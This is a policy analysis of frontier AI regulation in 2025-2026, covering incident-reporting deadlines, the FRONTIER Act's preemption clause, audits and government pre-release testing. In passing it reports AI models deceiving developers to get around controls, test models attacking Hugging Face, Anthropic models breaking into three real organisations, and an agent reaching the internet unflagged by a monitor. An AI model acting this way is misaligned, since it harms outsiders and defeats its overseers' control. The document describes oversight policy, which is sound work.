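California can fine a company that ignores its own safety framework, but to learn of violations it relies on what the company publishes, incident reports and employees who speak up. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, adds an annual independent audit, which lets a regulator check whether a company is keeping its published promises without waiting for an accident.

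Congress took up the same idea within weeks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Illinois vote came shortly before the first version of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. In July they introduced a narrower successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which describes such an audit in detail. Each year a large developer would hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its framework. Neither side could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would see unredacted records, speak to staff, and report any material departure from the framework and the reason for it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the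 developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Part of this clause's wording predates the Illinois legislation. The federal auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". California's SB 1047 used the same phrase in its audit clause in 2024. The federal drafters may have taken it from that bill or from a later one that had copied it. Either way, a duty from a bill that California's governor vetoed is now in a bipartisan federal bill, and the developers that would bear it never conceded it in California.

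Utah's HB 286 shows that reusing California's terms can give a bill little protection from opposition. The bill, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, used SB 53's main thresholds for computing power and annual revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and to report incidents to a state office within 15 days, the same period as in California. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

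A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. This seems to have done Fiefia little political harm, since he unseated a state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back.

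The difficulty of passing a Utah bill that mostly repeated California's terms suggests that those terms were not a floor for everyone. A floor binds only those who accepted the earlier terms or feel some pressure to match them. The White House had accepted nothing in Sacramento and was then trying to stop state AI laws in general. The bill's provisions on children and whistleblowers went beyond SB 53, but they are hard to blame because the letter rejected the whole bill. If they had been the only problem, the bill could have been fixed.

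### Reporting deadlines move both ways

Deadlines are the easiest terms to compare because they are numbers. If each deadline became a floor for the next text, later deadlines would be the same length or shorter. The table lists the main texts in order, including several that never became law.

| Text | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | 72 hours | The developer learns of an incident, or of facts that make one reasonable to believe in | California's attorney general |
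| RAISE as passed, June 2025 | 72 hours | As in SB 1047 | New York's attorney general and homeland security division |
| EU Code, July 2025 | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer learns that its model was involved | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| SB 53, September 2025 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident or the imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police |
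| RAISE as amended, early 2026 | 72 hours | The developer learns of an incident, or reasonably believes there was one | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Utah HB 286, died 2026 | 15 days | A safety incident | State Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A critical safety incident | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
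| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Facts that support a reasonable belief; for the 24-hour report, discovery | A new under secretary of commerce; for the 24-hour report, the police or another law enforcement agency |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | 15 days | A covered incident outside structured testing | Department of Homeland Security |

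The deadlines do not steadily tighten. California's went from 72 hours in the bill its governor vetoed to 15 days in the one he signed. Later, Utah and the June draft in Congress used 15 days, while New York and the July bill used 72 hours. The last two rows are especially hard to reconcile with the idea of a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of dangerous systems, was introduced on 23 July. The FRONTIER Act was introduced in the same chamber on the same day, with a deadline one-fifth as long.

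American drafters seem to have chosen between two existing clauses. The clause in SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours in an emergency. The June draft repeats it, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists both periods. The other clause gives companies 72 hours. In the FRONTIER Act, this period begins when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. That wording is close to the RAISE Act as passed, which was itself close to SB 1047. The July bill takes the 72-hour period from the New York texts and the emergency rule from SB 53.

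Both numbers predate AI developers' concessions. European data-protection law has given companies 72 hours to report a personal data breach since 2018. New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the RAISE office, gives banks and insurers the same 72 hours to report cyberattacks. The EU Code's limits of two, ten and fifteen days match those the AI Act sets for dangerous incidents with high-risk AI systems, such as ones used in medicine or hiring. These older rules would have been an obvious starting point for anyone drafting a deadline, whatever the companies had already accepted.

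The change between June and July is the one clear case of tightening by the same authors. The sponsors may have moved towards New York's term because they meant to displace New York's law and did not want to look weaker. They may also have been responding to the comments they had taken on the draft for weeks, or to the attack on Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July and the printed bill is dated 22 July, so the disclosure had little time to influence the text, though Hugging Face had announced the attack itself five days earlier. No public record shows which of these mattered.

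The deadlines also can't be compared on their own, because the texts define an incident differently. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both list four kinds of critical safety incident, in the same order and with much of the same wording: theft of or tampering with model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. But SB 53 counts theft, tampering and loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, a condition the federal bill doesn't have.

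If someone copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, SB 53 requires no report, while the EU Code requires one within five days and the FRONTIER Act within three. SB 53's omission matters more than the difference between 15 days and 72 hours, since a short deadline doesn't help when the event doesn't have to be reported. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap because it covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. It might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

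### OpenAI's shortcut and California's version of it

A company subject to several reporting rules would rather comply with one and have that satisfy the others. In a letter to Newsom the month before he signed SB 53, OpenAI asked for this treatment for developers that had signed the EU Code or a federal safety agreement.

The proposal would have made California's terms depend on texts the state did not control. A federal agreement, for instance, is between an agency and one company, and the two could later agree to loosen it. OpenAI's wording also required only a signature, so a developer could have signed, fallen short of what it signed, and still had an argument that it met Californian law.

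SB 53 does contain a much narrower deemed-compliance rule. According to the copy of the statute hosted by CounselStack, the Office of Emergency Services can designate federal laws, regulations or guidance whose incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" SB 53's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated federal rule, and the state will treat it as having met California's. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53.

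The differences from OpenAI's proposal all favour the state. Only federal rules qualify, so the EU Code does not. The shortcut covers only incident reports, so a developer must still publish a framework under SB 53 whatever it has signed elsewhere. A state office decides whether a federal rule is strict enough, and a developer must comply with the rule as well as sign up to it. OpenAI's version would have capped California's requirements at another forum's terms, whereas the enacted version makes California's terms a floor for any federal rule that replaces them. California did concede that the federal rule need not require any reports to the state.

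The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably qualify for designation, because it has a shorter deadline than SB 53 and a wider definition of an incident. If Congress passed the reporting rules and left state law alone, California could designate them, and developers would file a single report with the federal government. This weakens the argument that only preemption can spare companies from reporting the same event twice. The argument still has some force, because the California office is not required to designate a federal rule and other states would need similar clauses.

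### What the FRONTIER Act takes from the states

The FRONTIER Act copies the phrase in California's SB 53 that requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It also keeps SB 53's 30-day limit for explaining changes and its threshold for computing power. The legal think tank LawAI had already compared the June draft's transparency and reporting duties to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers at DLA Piper who thought that the draft drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

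The July bill goes beyond the states in several ways. It sorts developers into three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tier below. Any company that has trained a frontier model must report incidents and publish a report with each new model. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also publish a framework, undergo the annual audit and register with the Commerce Department. The low revenue threshold can cover a laboratory that spends heavily but sells little, which SB 53's threshold of $500 million a year can miss.

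The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a federally licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months. The verifier has a harder job than the annual auditor, who checks whether a company followed its own framework and can therefore pass a company whose framework is weak. The verifier must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. How to quantify those benefits and risks is left to regulations and the verifiers' own methods.

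The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings. The government would decide case by case whether to stop a model, whereas the Seoul commitments left that decision to developers. The bill doesn't require a company to stop merely because its model has crossed the company's published threshold.

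On most points that SB 53 covers, the federal text is as strict or stricter, as one would expect if state law had become the floor for Congress. But the sponsors also had a political reason to set stricter terms, since they were asking states to give up their own laws in return. On that view, the states' terms would still have worked as a minimum, but the reason would be that Congress wanted states to accept preemption, not that developers had already conceded them.

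One provision, however, would let the under secretary who runs the scheme raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. This makes sense if computing becomes cheap and harmless models start to cross the thresholds. But if better methods let a company train a dangerous model with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

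### Section 9(b) and the states' next bill

Section 9(b) would displace state law by barring states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The sponsors meant the clause to cover existing laws too, although the word "new" could suggest that those laws survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets. A court might still have to decide what "new" adds.

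Under the July bill, states could still pass generally applicable laws, protect minors, regulate the people and businesses that use AI systems, and set rules for their own purchases. Its preemption is narrower than that of the June draft, which would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Trahan's office expected the June draft to override a California law on disclosing summaries of training data. The July bill would preempt rules on training disclosures only where they relate to catastrophic risk, so the California law would probably survive.

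The July bill is harsher on duration than the June version because section 9(b) has no expiry date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June version would have expired after three years. Fiefia was still criticising the three-year clause as part of the FRONTIER Act in December.

This makes the bill both a floor and a ceiling. Once the federal duties began, a developer in California would face stricter requirements than it does under SB 53. But a state legislature could not later set a 48-hour deadline or require a mid-sized company to be audited every six months. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, objected that the June draft replaced a state floor with a federal ceiling. The objection also applies to section 9(b), even though its ceiling would be higher than the floor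 it replaced.

Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would take effect on enactment. Developers would then have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and the federal reporting system would not have to exist for 180 days. If Section 9 does cover existing laws, California would have to stop enforcing SB 53's framework duty up to a year before a federal one replaced it.

Section 9(b) would also preempt more than the federal duties it is meant to match. The bill requires incident reports only from companies that train models above 10²⁶ operations, but it would preempt state rules on safety incidents "involving an AI model", with no threshold. As drafted, it appears to stop a state from requiring reports from the developer of a smaller model, even though no federal rule would require them.

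### Who wants one rulebook

The sponsors argue that developers should answer to one set of rules on catastrophic risk. Rep. Obernolte's office presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the main trade group making this argument, estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion up to 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

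CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. That is a real burden for a company selling AI products in every state, but the count is little help in judging the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office named three state laws in the bill's subject area, and New York's copies much of California's. The bill would therefore remove few differences between state laws, and removing them can't account for the $600 billion.

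CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, put the case more modestly at a panel on 1 December, covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He said that preemption was not an end in itself and that the real question was whether there would be a harmonised national approach. He warned that states might define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would cost small businesses most. His concern about definitions applies to frontier AI law, because a single word in the definition of an incident can change what a company must report. His concern about small businesses hardly applies, because none of them trains a model with 10²⁶ operations.

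State legislators answer that Congress has left the work to them. On 16 June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the June draft. They warned that technology companies would "weaponize" it in court to get state measures struck down. Their worry that judges could stretch the clause seems fair, given the uncertain meaning of "new" in section 9(b). Fiefia, who signed the letter, told the December panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI" and that Congress can learn from the different approaches states test.

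He also conceded more than his side usually does. He said states should keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Section 9(b) divides responsibility in roughly this way. By that principle, his objections to the bill should be about whether the federal rules are good enough and how long they bind the states. But his own HB 286, which he plans to reintroduce, covers some of the risks he would leave to the federal government.

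The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argues against the administration that only Congress can displace state law. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a state law like Colorado's AI Act could be preempted by implication. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC also opposes preemption by a weak federal statute. Its director, Alan Butler, argues that Congress should match the strongest protections in state law, and that courts could then settle any direct conflicts between state and federal duties in the ordinary way. His proposal would make the strictest state protections the floor for the whole country. Developers would then have good reason to fight every state bill as if it were a national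 one, as Schelling's account predicts.

Some safety advocates were more willing to compromise. In a statement republished by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal so far. She welcomed its narrower preemption and its audits. But AVERI wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready, which would avoid the gap of up to a year that section 9 would create.

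### From ceiling to floor

On 19 November 2026, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that reverses the effect of section 9(b). It proposes "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave more protective ones in force. The stated purpose is "to create a federal floor". She has not published the revised bill's text.

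The summary leaves open who would decide whether a state law is more protective, and how. New York's 72-hour deadline matches the July bill's, while SB 53's 15-day deadline would presumably give way. But a future state law might combine a 48-hour deadline with a narrow definition of an incident. A judge comparing the laws term by term would keep the deadline and discard the definition, producing a rule that no legislature had written. If she compared the laws as a whole, she would have to weigh the shorter deadline against the narrower definition. Even a workable test would leave companies with the problem that Schruers described, because any state could still add its own duties.

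Trahan may advance the bill without Obernolte, her Republican partner, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Ted Lieu of California, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting a rival testing and audit bill with its own floor. He has said he would reject a bill that makes federal standards a ceiling.

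LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a record from September, shows no action on the introduced bill since its referral to two House committees on 23 July. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, it lapses and the sponsors must introduce it again.

The new majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, make a federal floor more likely than it was in July. But they are too small to pass one alone, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. President Trump has bristled at anything that might hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trahan will therefore need Republican votes, and the obvious request in return is the original section 9(b).

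## Government testing before release

Governments have also asked developers for access to new models before release, so that officials can look for dangerous abilities while there is still time to act. Britain announced such an arrangement in November 2023, and the American government has since signed agreements with five developers. Developers have given the two governments a good deal of access, but nearly all of it is under terms that outsiders can't read or that the developer is free to drop.

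### What the Bletchley participants agreed

At the Bletchley Park summit, ten countries, the EU and most of the leading Western developers endorsed a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, and agreed that testing should happen before and after a model's release.

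No company promised in the statement to hand over a model. The text sets no minimum testing period, does not mention versions with the safeguards removed, and gives governments no right to publish what they find. Governments said they would plan to share results with countries where a model was due for release, if they could do so safely.

The statement also gives the leading role to a developer's home country. Governments accepted a growing responsibility for outside evaluations of frontier models "developed within their countries", and would work with other governments "as appropriate". Most of the companies were American, so on a literal reading the US government had a better claim to test their models than the British government, which was hosting the summit and had just founded an AI Safety Institute to do such testing. Another clause preserved the responsibilities of governments in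 countries where companies release the models.

Britain's prime minister described a stronger deal that day. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, spoke of testing new models "before they are released" and said that companies would "deepen the privileged access" Britain had. In June 2023, according to the New Statesman, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already going to offer British researchers early access to their models. If the three companies made concessions to Britain, they made most of them five months before the summit.

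In February 2024 the new institute reported that it had started testing models before release, as Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024) noted. In April, Politico reported that most of the companies were not taking part. According to the summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with the institute before release, and only London-based Google DeepMind had. By then Anthropic had released Claude 3, the most powerful public model at the time.

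Both reports can be true, since one cooperative company is enough for an institute to start testing. Politico's sources may also have been unaware of some access, because institutes and developers rarely discuss unreleased models. The newsletter's writers concluded that the Bletchley commitments seemed to have fallen through. That is fair if the commitments are the ones Sunak described, but the statement itself contained no promise for the three companies to break. The events of April 2024 are therefore better evidence that developers had never agreed to a minimum than that they abandoned one.

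### Two American agreements, then five

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that each memorandum set out how the institute would get access to "major new models" before and after their public release. This was firmer than what was agreed at Bletchley, because a named company had agreed to give a named agency access to an identifiable set of models. But the announcement did not give the memoranda's terms on timing, safeguards, publication or withdrawal.

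Bletchley may have had little to do with the agreements. NIST presented them as building on President Biden's executive order on AI and the White House pledges of 2023. The agreements went further than the pledges, which gave no government agency access to unreleased models.

Pending regulation in California may also explain the agreements. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed them in the context of a push for regulation that included the state's "controversial" AI bill, SB 1047, which passed the legislature that same week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level", as quoted in SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. He added that the US needed to keep leading, so he may have been contrasting America with other countries,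 but with SB 1047 about to reach the governor, he probably had the states in mind too. OpenAI's 2025 letter to Governor Newsom showed that the company also used its agreement to federal testing as an argument for limiting what California could require.

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and continued its testing. In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the earlier partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

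By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers "frequently", but not always, supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and NIST did not explain who decides when they do. Testers need these versions because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out for someone who gets past the refusal. The agreements allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part.

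Pre-release access in the United States survived a change of president and a renegotiation, and spread from two companies to five. This is good evidence that a developer's concession to one government persists. It is weaker evidence that a concession in one forum becomes the floor in another, because the same agency was dealing with the same companies. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the 2026 terms are stricter, because the announcements would look the same if CAISI had gained better access to unprotected models but given up time to test them.

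The public also learns less from the testing than it once did. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head (*Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, carried by Independent en Español). Members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports had stopped. Two former officials told the AP that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre, which had by then been renamed again, to CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A developer can comply fully with its agreement and still not be tested very thoroughly.

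### The June order's thirty days

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme through which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they planned to release it to "other trusted partners". The 30-day limit was the first public figure for how long a government might have a model to itself.

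The order counts back from a model's release to selected organizations, which comes before its public release. Many news accounts, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, describe the period as 30 days before release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Under the order, the government's access would start no earlier than 2 August. It could also start on 30 August, only two days ahead of the banks and utilities, because the order allows "up to 30" days and sets no minimum.

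The 30-day maximum came out of a dispute. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it. The draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Neither side could point to an earlier public agreement that specified a number, so the 30 days look like a new compromise. Another government could now cite the figure as a precedent, but a developer could just as easily cite it as the most that even the US government asks for.

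The scheme covers fewer kinds of danger than the CAISI agreements. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme, although CAISI could still test it under the agreements. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's note, confirms that developers may decline to take part.

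*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the scheme by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. They had still not published it on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The order calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements to protect developers. These are reasonable for the details of an unreleased model, but the general rules for using the scheme do not obviously need the same protection. Keeping those rules secret also stops other governments from asking for the same terms.

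At the end of September, the White House and six companies signed an accord that relies on internal controls and outside auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the accord appears to move in the opposite direction from the June order.

### The EU can insist

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It must give reasons for the request and set a deadline. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover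 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office can require access to a model that is already on the market, but this isn't really a right to test before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The British and American institutes see some models earlier, but they can't require companies to provide access.

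| Arrangement | Which models | Time before release | Safeguards removed? | Publication of results | May the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | The next generation of frontier models | None set | Not mentioned | Governments plan to share results where safe | Yes |
| UK institute's access | Agreed with each company | Not disclosed | Yes, in at least one case | Terms not disclosed; the institute publishes some results | Yes |
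| US agreements, August 2024 | "Major new models" from Anthropic and OpenAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Signing was voluntary; exit terms not disclosed |
| US agreements, May 2026 | Models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Not disclosed | Frequently | Terms not disclosed; the centre has stopped publishing | Signing was voluntary; exit terms not disclosed |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Models above a classified threshold for cyber ability | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Not disclosed | Nondisclosure requirements, details secret | Yes |
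| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | General-purpose models on the EU market | None; the power applies after release | Not specified | Subject to the Act's confidentiality rules | Not without risking a fine |

The British row's example of removed safeguards is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that the institute tested the model before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off and published some of the results. In this case at least, Britain had no published agreement but got the same kind of access that the American centre gets "frequently".

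### Anthropic suspends outside cyber tests

Anthropic suspended external evaluations of its models' cyber abilities on 23 July 2026. A week later, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The evaluations resumed after several weeks, according to the company's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

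Anthropic had a good reason to stop the tests, which had harmed outsiders. The reason was also so embarrassing that it was unlikely to be an excuse to escape scrutiny. Still, the episode shows that a developer can decide on its own to withdraw access just after its models have done something an outside tester would want to study. NIST's announcements of the American agreements mention no duty to keep testing open. If the suspension also covered government testers, they would have had to wait until Anthropic was satisfied with its own repairs.

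By contrast, the resumption suggests that Anthropic regarded its earlier concession as a minimum, because it treated outside testing as normal and the halt as an exception. But a company that found the testing useful would behave the same way. Outside evaluators find flaws that the developer would otherwise have to find itself, and a favourable result reassures customers.

In October, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include notifying the government and confirming that agents are contained before they resume work. A shared procedure might make the next suspension shorter, or at least let a tester know what a developer must fix before access returns.

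### Washington asks to go first

Britain lost access to another model because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold their newest models from the British institute until the American government had tested them. Reuters reported the request, citing Politico, in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* gave the reason as "Because they’re American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The administration wanted time to secure American systems before partners received the models.

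Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described as available only to some American organisations. It also wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary of the Politico story. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The company did not comment on the White House's request, so it is likely but unconfirmed that the request led Anthropic to withhold the model.

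The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but stressed that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. If the American policy applied to every new frontier model, it probably gave Washington access first and London access later, since a ban on sharing with Britain would have prevented that test. This order fits the June scheme, in which the American government gets a model before "other trusted partners" and helps to choose those partners.

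The request is also more consistent with the Bletchley statement than British ministers might like. The statement gave governments a role in evaluating models developed in their own countries, which is roughly what the American official claimed. The request conflicted with the statement's aim of collaboration, but the text did not make collaboration a duty.

By 11 October the White House had reversed its decision. Citing The Telegraph, Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Britain was preparing to press for tougher security and international regulation of AI. British officials had good reason to want something firmer than goodwill, because a third party had just interrupted an arrangement they had spent three years building.

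### Did access in one capital help the other?

There is some evidence that early commitments on government testing carried over into later agreements. Britain agreed a testing partnership with the American institute when it launched its own, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In April 2024 the two institutes pledged to work "seamlessly" together on research, safety evaluations and guidance, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. When NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, it planned to work closely with the British institute on feedback to both companies. Late in 2024 the institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings.

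Within eight months of Politico's report that neither company was sharing unreleased models with Britain, both were doing so, and the American agreements came in between. The same companies gave both governments comparable access, and NIST's announcement links the two governments in writing. Together with the order of events, this makes a reasonable case that the American concession helped the British institute, which is the reverse of what one would expect if Bletchley had set the floor.

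This isn't a strong case, because Britain was negotiating for itself throughout. The companies had offered early access in June 2023, and by late 2024 the institute had spent a year hiring staff and convincing developers that it could test a model without leaking it. Public statements from Anthropic and OpenAI don't show whether they agreed because Washington already had access, but their correspondence with the institute might.

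The link from Britain to America is weaker still. The two companies negotiating with the American government in August 2024 had reportedly not yet granted Britain access, in which case American negotiators could not have cited that access as a minimum. Altman's comment stressed the national level, and the California bill gave both companies a separate reason to sign. By May 2026 a new factor, fear of AI-assisted hacking, was pushing every government towards early testing at the same time. Anthropic had announced in April that it would give its Mythos model to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences before a wider release.

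EU legislators imposed the evaluation power, so the EU did not need a developer's earlier consent. EU negotiators were at Bletchley, but the power applies mainly after release, so it is not a stricter version of a promise to test beforehand.

Early access is also less likely than a published safety framework to spread to other governments. Once a company publishes a framework for one government, every other government can read it. A developer has to arrange access to an unreleased model separately with each tester, each tester adds a risk of leaks, and the first government to get access may prefer that others wait. A developer that has given Washington early access has shown that it can do the same for London, which makes a refusal harder to justify on technical grounds. But the developer now also needs Washington's goodwill, which for a few weeks in September 2026 seems to have mattered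 more than its record of sharing with Britain.

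## Independent assessors and auditors in autumn 2026

Developers can also let private bodies examine their models. In autumn 2026 this idea appeared in California law, an offer by Anthropic, a White House accord, a declaration in Paris and OpenAI's agreements with four research groups. The EU's Code of Practice had contained a version of it for a year. The same few companies faced most of these texts within three months, so the autumn is a good period in which to check whether concessions in one forum became the minimum in later ones. But security incidents that summer could have pushed every forum in the same direction.

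"Independent assessment" can mean auditing a company's internal controls, which checks whether the company follows its own procedures, or evaluating the model itself, sometimes during training. For example, a developer might run a monitoring program that flags any AI agent trying to reach the internet, and require staff to review each flag within a day. An auditor might sample a month of flags, find that staff reviewed 98% of them on time, and report that the control works. An evaluator might find that the model can reach the internet in a way the monitor never flags. An evaluation requires much more access than an audit, so a developer that agrees to an audit hasn't agreed to an evaluation.

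### The EU Code's rule and its exceptions

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

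The first exception suits minor upgrades but is hard to use for a new flagship model that is more capable than the last one. The second is broader than it looks, because few groups do this work and the developer decides which of them are qualified. A shortage of evaluators would therefore weaken the rule when many developers were releasing models.

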